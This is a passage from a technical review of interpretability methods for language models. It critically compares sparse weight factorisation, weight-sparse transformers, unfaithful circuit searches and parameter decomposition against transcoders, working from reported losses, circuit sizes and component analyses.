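It is less clear whether fine-tuning recovers GPT-2's own computations. It trained the model to predict FineWeb-Edu text, not to match the original model's predictions. OpenAI didn't train GPT-2 on that collection, so the model can improve just by learning its style. *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, a model of the same size trained only on FineWeb-Edu, reaches a loss of 3.08, about 0.2 nats better than the original GPT-2. Some of the 0.46 nats that fine-tuning regained may therefore come from adapting to the text.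 The learning rate was very low, so no single entry can have moved far, but millions of small changes can still alter a model's behaviour.

Two further measurements would help separate recovery from adaptation: the KL divergence between the fine-tuned factors and the original model, and the original model's loss after the same fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues report neither for the full model.

### Exact components with dense connections

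Splitting the matrix into any components, sparse or not, could produce the smaller circuits. To check, Yan and colleagues built two exact decompositions of the same GPT-2 matrix. One was the full SVD. For the other, they drew a random orthogonal matrix Q (its rows are perpendicular and have length one) and set B = Q and A = WQᵀ, so that AB = W. They repeated this with ten random matrices. Both decompositions reproduce the model's loss to within a few millionths of a nat, and each component has 3,840 connections.

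Both needed more connections than the sparse factors to reach the same sufficiency or necessity. Much of this difference follows from arithmetic, because a circuit with the same number of average sparse components has 2.5 times fewer connections at s = 0.5 and 5 times fewer at s = 0.75.

The number of components is a harder test for the sparse factors, because sparsity doesn't automatically reduce it. They needed fewer components in most comparisons, which suggests that they separate the model's computations better. But the SVD and even the random matrices were competitive on indirect object identification, and on the docstring task when the required necessity was low. If a random basis does about as well on a task, needing few components is weak evidence that those components are meaningful.

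This matters for methods that interpret singular vectors directly. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies the SVD to the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models and treats each term as a "detector-effector unit", which detects a pattern in the input and writes a corresponding output. The method, Native Network Anatomy (NaNA), requires no training and loses no accuracy. In experiments, it identifies the units that contribute most to a prediction. *Beyond Components* similarly looks for separate computations along singular directions within single attention heads and MLPs.

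Singular vectors must be perpendicular, but a network's features need not be. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* finds that the two do line up in a model whose features are directly observable, and derives conditions under which we should expect this. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026) argues that most work uses the SVD to inspect a matrix without testing whether it divides the matrix into usable mechanisms. It applies the SVD to blocks of columns instead. It reports that its checks pass for all 182 matrices it examined in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, after an adjustment for two of the seven kinds of matrix.

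The random control would be useful in all of this work, because perfect reconstruction is not evidence that the components are the right ones.

### How fair is the comparison with other methods?

Yan and colleagues compare their method with transcoders and with two variants of adversarial parameter decomposition. One variant keeps the original objective, which matches the language model's output probabilities. The other, which Yan and colleagues adapted for the comparison, matches the output of the replaced matrix. On the GPT-2 matrix, the replacements in the circuit comparison had these costs:

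| Replacement | Tokens used | Cross-entropy increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors, s = 0.5 | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| Transcoder, 3,072 units | 2.05 million | 0.0005 |
| Transcoder, 12,288 units | 2.05 million | 0.0010 |
| Adapted parameter decomposition | 4.19 million | 0.0009 |

At these similar losses, the sparse factors needed far fewer connections on all four tasks, and also fewer components. The advantage survived when Yan and colleagues set the ablated units to zero instead of their average. In that test, the s = 0.75 factors kept the full greater-than score with 12,303 connections, compared with 184,320 for the smaller transcoder. (This pair isn't matched, since the s = 0.75 factors have a loss increase of 0.0083.)

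That fifteenfold gap has two sources. Each transcoder unit has 3,840 connections, so the transcoder circuit contains 48 units. If the chosen sparse components were of average size, there would be about 16 of them. The sparse circuit would then have a third as many components, each with a fifth as many connections. The sparse method optimises for few connections per component, whereas the other methods' training does not reward this, and they would presumably look better if it did.

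Methods such as adversarial parameter decomposition are trained to use few components on each input, rather than few connections per component. Goodfire, the company that published adversarial parameter decomposition, names this as an aim of the method. In Sparse Weight Decomposition, each component multiplies the input by its read vector and applies no threshold. The result is almost never exactly zero, so nearly all 768 components are active on every token. Yan and colleagues don't compare the methods by the number of units active per input, a measure on which Sparse Weight Decomposition would probably come last.

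This difference also affects the accuracy comparison. The original form of adversarial parameter decomposition never came close enough in cross-entropy to be included in the circuit tests, even after 1.6 billion tokens. Yan and colleagues attribute this to its objective, which concerns the model's final output rather than the output of the replaced matrix. That can't be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy also measures the final output. They also ran the decomposition with its less important components turned down on each input, which the sparse factors don't require. This step caused nearly all of the loss increase in the language model of Bushnaq and colleagues.

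The setup may also have disadvantaged the adapted variant. On Qwen3.5-27B, a network with a hidden layer of only 12 units predicted the importance of 12,288 components. But Yan and colleagues leave this network out of the connection count, which makes the variant's circuits look smaller than they are.

A tolerance of 0.001 nats is also loose when the loss increases being compared are themselves about 0.001 nats. For example, the smaller transcoder's increase is 40% below that of the sparse factors. On Qwen3.5-27B, the larger transcoder and the parameter decomposition fell outside the tolerance.

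Transcoders normally replace a whole MLP, including the nonlinear step between its two matrices, so replacing a single matrix is an unusual use of them. When Yan and colleagues replaced the whole MLP of layer 8, the sparse factors often needed fewer connections than the transcoder to reach the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of sufficiency and number of units.

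The sparse factors need less data than the trained methods, but the savings are easy to misread because the tokens are counted differently. According to the code repository, *Sparse Weight Decomposition*, the figure for the sparse factors counts calibration tokens, while the figure for the trained methods counts every token the optimiser processed, including repeats. The solver also starts from the original weights and reuses each token's contribution to the Gram matrix in every round. Yan and colleagues say they are comparing data, not computation, and anyone choosing a method by the resources it needs would have to know both.

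### Counting connections and inspecting components

The evidence for smaller circuits covers five models and up to four tasks, but consists entirely of counts. A component with 576 inputs and 192 outputs is smaller than one with 3,072 and 768, but a person may still be unable to interpret it. Yan and colleagues looked at individual components in only a few cases, all in GPT-2 Small.

The largest of these, a check of the greater-than circuit, ranked 9,208 components from the second MLP matrix of every layer by their contribution to the task. The language model GPT-5.5 then proposed labels for the top two components in each of layers 6, 8 and 10, based on the 20 passages that most activated each component. Four of the six labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits a task about years. The other two concerned punctuation and species names.

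The check covered only six components, and the highest-ranked of them came 32nd. The top 31 are all in layers that the check left out. The passages came from just 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, and most of the published excerpts seem to be about lobsters, with body lengths, depths and the years when naturalists named each species. Many components might get a number-related label on text like that. Labeling randomly chosen components would show how many, but Yan and colleagues don't report any such labels.

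Yan and colleagues also used a component to edit the model. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", they changed the weights along one component's read direction to favour "down" over "left". The gap between the two scores grew from 3.26 to 3.48, with almost no effect on seven unrelated prompts. Editing with a randomly chosen component or a standard fine-tuning method had larger side effects for a similar change. An edit based directly on the prompt's activations did better than the component edit. The component edit took its write direction from the two answer words, so it tests only what the component reads. They chose this component after screening eight prompts.

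Removing one component from an attention head in layer 9 shifted the head's attention sharply towards the first word of the sentence and changed one attention probability by 0.775. The sparse factors had closely reproduced the head's original pattern, so the effect probably reflects GPT-2 itself. This was the clearest response among 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and component pair, so it isn't typical.

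Even a component with a clear label may interact with others. In the second MLP matrix of layer 8, the components' contributions to the output were nearly uncorrelated, apart from a few pairs. In the first matrix, the components feed into a nonlinear function, so the effect of removing two together differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Yan and colleagues found that these interactions were widespread but mostly moderate, and they warn against assuming that every component is independent or has a single meaning.

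## Is it cheaper to train the network to be sparse from the start?

A network trained to have few nonzero weights needs no reconstruction, because its weights are already the simple parts. But training a sparse language model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary (dense) one of similar ability. The resulting explanation also covers only the new model, so a researcher who wants to understand an existing model still has to show that the two work in the same way.

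### Forcing weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train small GPT-2-style models to predict Python code. After every training step, they keep the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the number of weights they keep falls until about halfway through training. The optimiser still computes an update for every weight, so a zeroed weight can return if it grows large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

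The models keep one dense part, a table that adjusts each prediction using only the latest token. Its entries are easy to interpret because they record which tokens tend to follow which, and the sparse weights no longer need to store these frequencies.

Other methods can also encourage sparse connections, but Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that zeroing the weights is the most straightforward way to ensure that no interference weights remain. Interference weights are connections that exist only because of superposition and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

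### Smaller circuits and the effect of width

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by circuit size on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. For each task, they search for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. A circuit's units are individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to the vector that carries information between layers. To find the circuit, they learn an on/off switch for each unit and hold the units that are switched off at their average activations. Circuit size is the number of nonzero weights that connect the remaining units.

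Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. As with the sparse factors in the previous section, some of this gap exists because a sparse model has fewer weights between the same number of units. But a later replication that counted units instead of weights also found smaller circuits in most comparisons, so having fewer weights doesn't explain the whole gap.

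The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer help produce two signals, one for the presence of an opening quote and one for its type. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the quote and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to check them all. Circuits for harder tasks are less tidy, and some of their units also do other jobs.

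At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights have smaller circuits but predict text less well. Gao and colleagues found this in models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and roughly ten million to a billion weights in total, counting the zeros. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both capability and interpretability. A wider model has more possible places for each nonzero weight, and each of its neurons has fewer connections on average. This is another form of the three-way trade-off described earlier, because the simpler parts and better accuracy come from having more parts. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

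### The price in computation

Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying units, compared with about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units, according to Gao and colleagues. Training is also slow because the updates remain dense even when the weights are sparse. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones, and that it is infeasible to use them to fully interpret the most capable models.

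Researchers also haven't found a way to keep sparsely trained models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which Barez and colleagues still listed as a challenge in November 2026. Large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in the existing small models, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Sparse training has no clear accuracy advantage to offset these problems, since Yan and colleagues reached about the same loss by factorising and fine-tuning GPT-2 with the same number of nonzero weights.

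Limiting the number of active neurons seems to require fewer resources. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP but only 8 active at a time. They asked a language model to describe each of 100 neurons and then predict from the description which passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons to reach that loss. They estimate that cutting the number of active neurons in their sparse models from 64 to 8 requires only 2.3 times the width. The neurons still have dense connections, so this method provides per-input sparsity but not connection sparsity.

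### Bridges to an existing model

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise: making a model's attention sparse after ordinary training. This still changes the model. Gao and colleagues instead leave the dense model unchanged and train a sparse model beside it, with a "bridge" before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back.

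The training has three goals besides predicting text:

- The encoders and decoders should predict one model's activations from the other's.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from there, the output should match the dense model's, as measured by KL divergence.
- The output should also match when the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

If each of the L layers can come from either model, there are 2ᴸ possible hybrids. Training covers only the hybrids that switch models once, so it doesn't directly enforce agreement when the computation switches more than once.

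Gao and colleagues tested the bridges with two edits, both on a four-layer dense model. They first changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel from double to single and sent the change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. The second edit was to a channel that tracks whether a line began with a word such as "while", in which case the line should end in a colon. The probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

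These edits show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that affects the intended behaviour, but the two models may still compute the quote type differently, because different computations can produce the same signal. Gao and colleagues report no overall fidelity score, such as the cross-entropy increase when sparse layers replace dense ones, so we can't compare bridges with the decompositions in the previous section. They call the results preliminary. To save computation, they suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of inputs that matter for safety, such as examples of deception or refusal.

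### Can a single weight have a description?

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim test whether one short description can say when a weight matters across the whole training distribution. For each weight they sample from the MLPs, they:

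1. Set the weight to zero and measure the KL divergence from the original model's prediction at every token.
2. Collect the tokens that account for 90% of the total divergence, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Ask a language model for 100 short Python functions that say whether the weight matters at a given token.
4. Score each function and keep the best.

The score compares two partial repairs. Let D be the increase in cross-entropy from removing the weight everywhere. Then

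recovery = 1 − (increase with the weight restored only where the function is true) / D

inverse = 1 − (increase with the weight restored only where the function is false) / D

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If restoring it only where the function is true reduces that increase to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the function is false reduces the increase to 0.0009, inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which are both 0.9 here. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function is true for at most half of all tokens. The second condition rules out descriptions that are almost always true.

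Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then rescore the chosen functions on new text. The strictest measure, the robust rate, requires the average score over ten new samples to pass reliably. They tested the Python model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model that Jacob Drori trained on simple English stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The percentages of nonzero weights that passed were:

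| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, consistent with the "new text" column.

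Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The sparse one has about six times the robust rate, but about nine in ten of its nonzero weights still fail. The true share of understandable weights may be higher, because most of the functions use only one token and can't express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function had access to only the current token, and 0.83 when it also had access to up to eight previous tokens. The absolute rates are also uncertain, since changing the language model that writes the functions shifted them by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A passing function also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

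### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) carried out the replication mentioned earlier and then checked whether the small circuits match what the models do. Drori trained the sparse models as separate two-layer networks, alongside bridges to a small dense model, but the results don't use the bridges. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe this work as joining a sparse core to a dense output head, but Drori describes no such head.

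Drori found four signs that the circuits are unfaithful:

- The search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a boy must continue with "is" and a sentence about a girl with "when". It needed only about 30 units to exceed 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for a similar loss on the real task of choosing "he" or "she".
- In one circuit for the real task, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence. In the full model, the same head attends strongly to the name.
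- Some units changed their meaning. One was active on female names in the circuit but on male names in the full model.
- Some circuits failed on slightly different inputs. Drori searched for circuits using sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit can succeed on these by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly use the first name. Many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss gave it a probability near zero.

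Circuits can reach the right answer in the wrong way because the search can delete units whose effects cancel. Suppose three units add 3, −3 and 1 to the score of the correct answer. Deleting the first two leaves the total at 1, so the third looks like a complete explanation even though the deleted units have large effects. Normalisation adds to the problem because it rescales activations. When most units are gone, it amplifies the few that remain, so a small contribution can decide the answer. Drori found that fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger. This change improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

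Drori attributes the problem to the search for circuits rather than to sparse training itself. Drori set deleted units to zero, which gave smaller circuits than holding them at their average values, but suspects that using averages would have made the circuits more faithful. With averages, however, even the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 100 units.

Gao and colleagues used averages and have better evidence for at least one of their circuits. That circuit determines whether a list should end with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and both the full model and dense models of similar ability made these mistakes. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant unit's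 activation with one from other text.

The problem also occurs outside sparse models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a popular type of transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output.

Minimising only circuit size and task loss is therefore a poor way to find circuits, because the search will select a shortcut whenever it is smaller than the model's real method. In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition proposes letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant units to delete. In the example above, the adversary could delete the first unit and leave the second, which would change the total from 1 to −2 and expose the false explanation. Drori suggests building a measure of faithfulness into the search and then checking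 whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

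## What does it cost to explain each input with few components?

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into components so that only a few matter for any one input, even if each has thousands of connections. On the 67-million-parameter language model from the earlier sections, keeping about 205 components per token raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, a level the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training compute. The method has gone through three versions since January 2025, and several of the changes addressed conflicts between training losses.

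### Whole-network components

Braun and colleagues introduced the original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component is a complete set of weights for the network, so it can span several layers and have any rank. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the target model's weights and the sum of the components.
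- The minimality loss is the difference between the target model's output and the output of a network built from only the k most important components for the input.
- The simplicity loss charges for the singular values of the components in use, which pushes most of these values towards zero and keeps the rank low.

The method estimates importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the weights. This takes little compute, but it can poorly predict the effect of removing a whole component. For example, if a function has levelled off, its slope is close to zero even though removing its input would change the output a lot.

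Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose correct decomposition is known. In the superposition models described earlier, each feature should get one component, equal to that feature's column of W. The learned components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 for five features in two dimensions and 0.996 for 40 features in ten. But they were only 89% and 94% of the correct length, respectively.

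This is the same kind of shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. The simplicity loss rewards smaller singular values, while the faithfulness loss requires the components to add up to the full weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* points out that other components then become less clean because they have to make up for what the shrunken ones lack. Braun and colleagues also suspect that interference between features played a part, because each component learned a little of the other components' functions to reproduce that interference.

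A harder toy model has 100 inputs and only 50 neurons, and learns to compute x + ReLU(x) for each input. Several neurons help compute each function, so examining neurons one at a time would be confusing. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues then switched off half of the components. The output barely changed if the components for the active inputs stayed on, but the error rose sharply if they were among those switched off. Some components also carried part of another function, so switching them off occasionally disrupted that function too.

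Two problems kept the method from being used on real networks. The first is that researchers have to choose k, the number of active components, in advance, and the results depend heavily on it. If k is too high, the method activates more components than an input needs and spreads one function over several of them. The right k is known for a toy model but not for a language model. The second problem is memory, because every component is as large as the network itself.

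### Learned importance and random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published in June 2025, dealt with the memory problem by making every component a rank-one part of a single matrix. For the language model discussed below, 38,912 components that each span the whole network would require storing about 1.1 trillion numbers, while the same number of rank-one components requires 121 million. However, this method splits a computation that spans several matrices into separate components, which researchers then have to group.

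The new version also replaced k and the gradients with causal importance, the learned score from 0 to 1 introduced earlier. A small network predicts a score g for each component on each input. The method then multiplies the component by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on. With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The score is therefore a lower limit on how far training can turn the component down.

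Training keeps the faithfulness loss and adds three new losses. Two measure how far the masked model's output is from the target model's, one with every matrix masked at once and the other with a single matrix masked at a time. The third penalizes importance, using the sum of gᵖ over all components for some positive power p.

The importance penalty conflicts with the two output losses. If every score were 1, the masks would change nothing and the output would match perfectly, but the explanation of each input would include every component. If every score were 0, the masks would often turn down components that the output depends on. Training should therefore lower a score only as far as it can without changing the output too much.

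Random partial ablation is stricter than switching off all the unimportant components together. In the previous section's example, three units added 3, −3 and 1 to a score. Random masks would turn the first two down by different amounts, so their effects would no longer cancel and both would have to count as important. This makes explanations longer, but it stops them from leaving out large effects that happen to cancel.

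The new penalty doesn't shrink the components, because it applies to the importance scores and not to the weights. On the same two superposition models, the components had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the correct ones, and their lengths were 99% and 101% of the correct length. A slightly low score also does little harm. For example, a score of 0.95 allows training to turn a component down by up to 5%, but a researcher can still leave it fully on.

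*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* added another test by inserting a 2×2 identity matrix into the model with five features and two dimensions. This matrix has rank two, so it should need only two components, however many are available. The method had 20 components available for each matrix and used five for the original matrix and two for the identity. The attribution-based version failed on this model. A transcoder could keep splitting the identity into more units, each covering a narrower range of inputs.

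In the toy model with 100 functions, setting the weight on the importance penalty too low left several components active for a single function. Setting it too high pushed the scores of needed components far below 1 and made the output less accurate. The high weight also split the matrix that writes the neurons' results into about 100 components, when 50 would be enough. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this extra splitting mostly disappears if training can't make the masks slightly negative, so it was largely a side effect of the implementation.

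For that output matrix, the attribution-based version found roughly one component per function, while the stochastic version found 50 components that are all active on every input, effectively a single rank-50 component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that the earlier result came from a bad choice of k, but also says that its researchers were originally unsure which result was right. This part of the toy model is therefore weaker evidence than the superposition models, where the right answer was clear beforehand.

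If every input actually uses the whole matrix, no choice of components will make the explanation of an input short.

### From toy models to small transformers

In language models, a component's importance at one token can depend on the other tokens. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The second "bank" probably matters more for "manager" than the first, but a predictor that scores each token separately may give both the same score. They added a small attention network so that the predictor can use the rest of the text.

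They first decomposed a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier copy of a marker token and repeat the token that followed it. The expected solution has two steps. The first layer records, at the token after the earlier marker, that a marker came before it. The second layer then uses this information at the final marker to find that token and copy it.

The decomposition matched this account. Five of the six matrices each used one component, mostly at the expected positions. The sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token, used 11 components, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think one direction isn't enough to tell 128 possible tokens apart.

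The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, but its first-layer attention patterns differed, with an average KL divergence of 0.385, so a good match at the output doesn't guarantee a match at every step. Training covered only the final prediction, which depends on the first layer's attention at just one position, so the patterns elsewhere were probably free to change.

Christensen and Smith's second experiment decomposed GPT-2 Small on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most of the model is unused, and the optimiser can build a new, smaller circuit from the spare components instead of finding the original one. To prevent this, they replaced only a random subset of the matrices at a time, so that the components had to work alongside the original weights.

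The result had 96 active components in total, which the paper describes as a 99% reduction in size. That overstates the simplification, because an attention head with no active query or key components still works by spreading its attention evenly. Removing some of the component directions from the original GPT-2 gave more convincing evidence. Removing one direction for "Woods" in the first layer's MLP made "golf" much less likely. For "basketball", the largest effect came from removing one direction for "Kobe" and another for "Bryant". Each edit had little effect on the other sentence. This suggests that the directions matter in GPT-2 itself, at least for these two facts.

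### Decomposing a whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues published the adversarial version in April 2026. Random masks rarely hit on the most damaging combination of ablations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks alone, they could find masks that only turned down supposedly unimportant components and still made the output match worse than chance. The new version therefore also searches for harmful values of r during training, although a longer search can still find damaging ones afterwards. The total loss is:

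½ × output mismatch under adversarial masks
+ ½ × output mismatch under random masks
+ 0.0002 × importance penalty
+ 0.0001 × frequency penalty
+ 10,000,000 × mean squared error in the weights

KL divergence measures the output mismatch, and the frequency penalty discourages components that matter on many inputs. Each matrix also gets a Delta component, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the other components, so that all the components sum exactly to the matrix.

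These coefficients determine how much accuracy is given up for a shorter explanation. At the end of training, the importance and frequency penalties together added about 0.22 to the total loss. Divided among roughly 205 components, that is about 0.001 per component per token. Very roughly, a component has to reduce the average output mismatch by 0.001 nats to be worth including. Larger coefficients would give shorter and less accurate explanations.

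The target model has four layers and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of its weights, but not the tables that convert between tokens and activations. Of the 9,972 components in use, an average of 205 have an importance above zero at any one token. That is between eight and nine per matrix, while each matrix has a rank of up to 768. These 205 components contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, at most about 3% of the number of weights in the decomposed matrices.

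The number of components varies widely between layers. The second layer has 848 in use and needs about 19 per token, while the fourth has 3,472 and needs 92. The total across layers also depends on how "in use" is defined. The figure of 9,972 counts every component with an average importance above one in a million. In a separate test, Bushnaq and colleagues counted components active at least once per million tokens and found between 6,500 and 7,000.

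The short explanations depend on a separate eight-layer network that predicts the importance scores. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the target model has. It reads the target model's activations at all 24 matrices, so a researcher has to run the target model before finding out which components matter. Nobody has explained how the importance network computes its scores. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the target model.

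### Loss under different masks

The loss depends on which components stay on. Bushnaq and colleagues report the following results, all without the Delta components:

| Components left on | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
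| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Nearly all of the increase in loss comes from leaving components out. The row for an importance above 0 uses an average of 205 components per token. Its loss is 0.23 nats above the target model's, so the typical probability of the correct token is about 21% lower.

Random masks don't reduce the explanation to a few components, although their row looks better. They leave a component with zero importance at half strength on average, so thousands of supposedly unimportant components still contribute. The difference between 2.84 and 2.94 shows that together these components matter a little.

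Bushnaq and colleagues say they could lower the 2.94 and get almost perfect reconstruction with only the important components on if they trained for it directly. They chose not to, because the optimiser could then find components that give the right output on each input without reflecting how the model computes it. Their training instead requires the output to stay accurate across many different combinations of the unimportant components. Some of the 0.23 nats therefore comes from this stricter requirement.

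Bushnaq and colleagues compare their decomposition with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute when it replaced the activations of one layer. Their decomposition recovers 11.8% in the comparable setting while covering every layer. The comparison is weak because the two models differ enormously in size and training.

### What the components do

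Many components in the second layer's attention have recognisable triggers. One is important on conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another on words for positions in time, such as "December" and "2002". Others depend on where a token is in the text, and some matter mainly on the first few tokens, regardless of what those tokens are.

A few components are needed on almost every token. One query component in this layer matters on 96.7% of tokens and one key component on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens in several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of the mechanism. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing most other query components had little effect.

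Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a component that is active when the model is about to complete an emoticon, and changed its output so that the model favours the letter "o", as in ":o". The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method had smaller side effects when trained on 947 examples. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had smaller side effects on nearby tokens but larger ones on other text. They say they deliberately picked a favourable case.

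### The comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the main alternative for explaining each input with few units. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds on the same language model. A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP, while each unit of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. They replaced all four MLPs with transcoders at once and measured how much cross-entropy increased.

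The decomposition had a smaller increase than both kinds of transcoder at the same level of sparsity, under all three ways of counting active units. But the comparison was uneven. The transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations, while the decomposition was trained to match the model's final output, which is much closer to what the test measures. The decomposition was also trained on about 26 times as many tokens.

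Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders to match the final output, in two ways. In one, each transcoder received activations that already contained the errors of the earlier transcoders. In the other, it received clean activations from the original model. The increases in cross-entropy for the per-layer transcoders were:

| Replacement | Tested with earlier errors | Tested on clean activations |
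|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

With matched objectives, the decomposition is no longer more accurate. The best transcoders equal or beat it in the setting they trained for. In the other setting, however, they do far worse. A transcoder that trains with earlier errors learns to correct them, and when it gets clean activations, it presumably corrects errors that aren't there. This means that it has learned something other than the MLP's own computation. (Oddly, the decomposition's increase here is larger than the 0.23 nats from masking all 24 matrices. The two tests may have used different text or settings.)

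Transcoders trained one layer at a time on the final output were more robust. The loss rose by 0.13 to 0.19 nats when Bushnaq and colleagues replaced a single MLP with a transcoder, and by 0.56 to 0.99 nats when they replaced all four MLPs.

Intruder detection, described earlier, tests the interpretability side of the trade-off. With importances below 0.1 ignored, the decomposition's components scored about as well as the transcoders trained on each layer's activations, which are less accurate than the decomposition. They scored better than the transcoders trained on the final output, which match its accuracy. Neither kind of transcoder therefore matches the decomposition on both accuracy and coherence. This is a real advantage, but the evidence comes from one small model and a test that covers only what triggers a component.

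Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that their method avoids feature splitting, where making more units available breaks broad units into narrower ones. When they varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder units in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

Their second piece of evidence is weaker. They compared small and large versions of each method and found that 57% of per-layer transcoder units in the small version had more than one close match in the large one, compared with only 2.7% of the decomposition's components. However, the decomposition's components vary a lot between runs anyway, so few would have even one close match.

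The components vary between runs that differ only in their random starting point. The best matches between read vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.52, and those between write vectors 0.48. Per-layer transcoders reach 0.81 when trained on each layer's activations, but only 0.44 when trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a list of 205 components is one of several possible explanations of an input, and a researcher shouldn't treat any single component as a fixed part of the model.

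### Larger parts and higher fidelity

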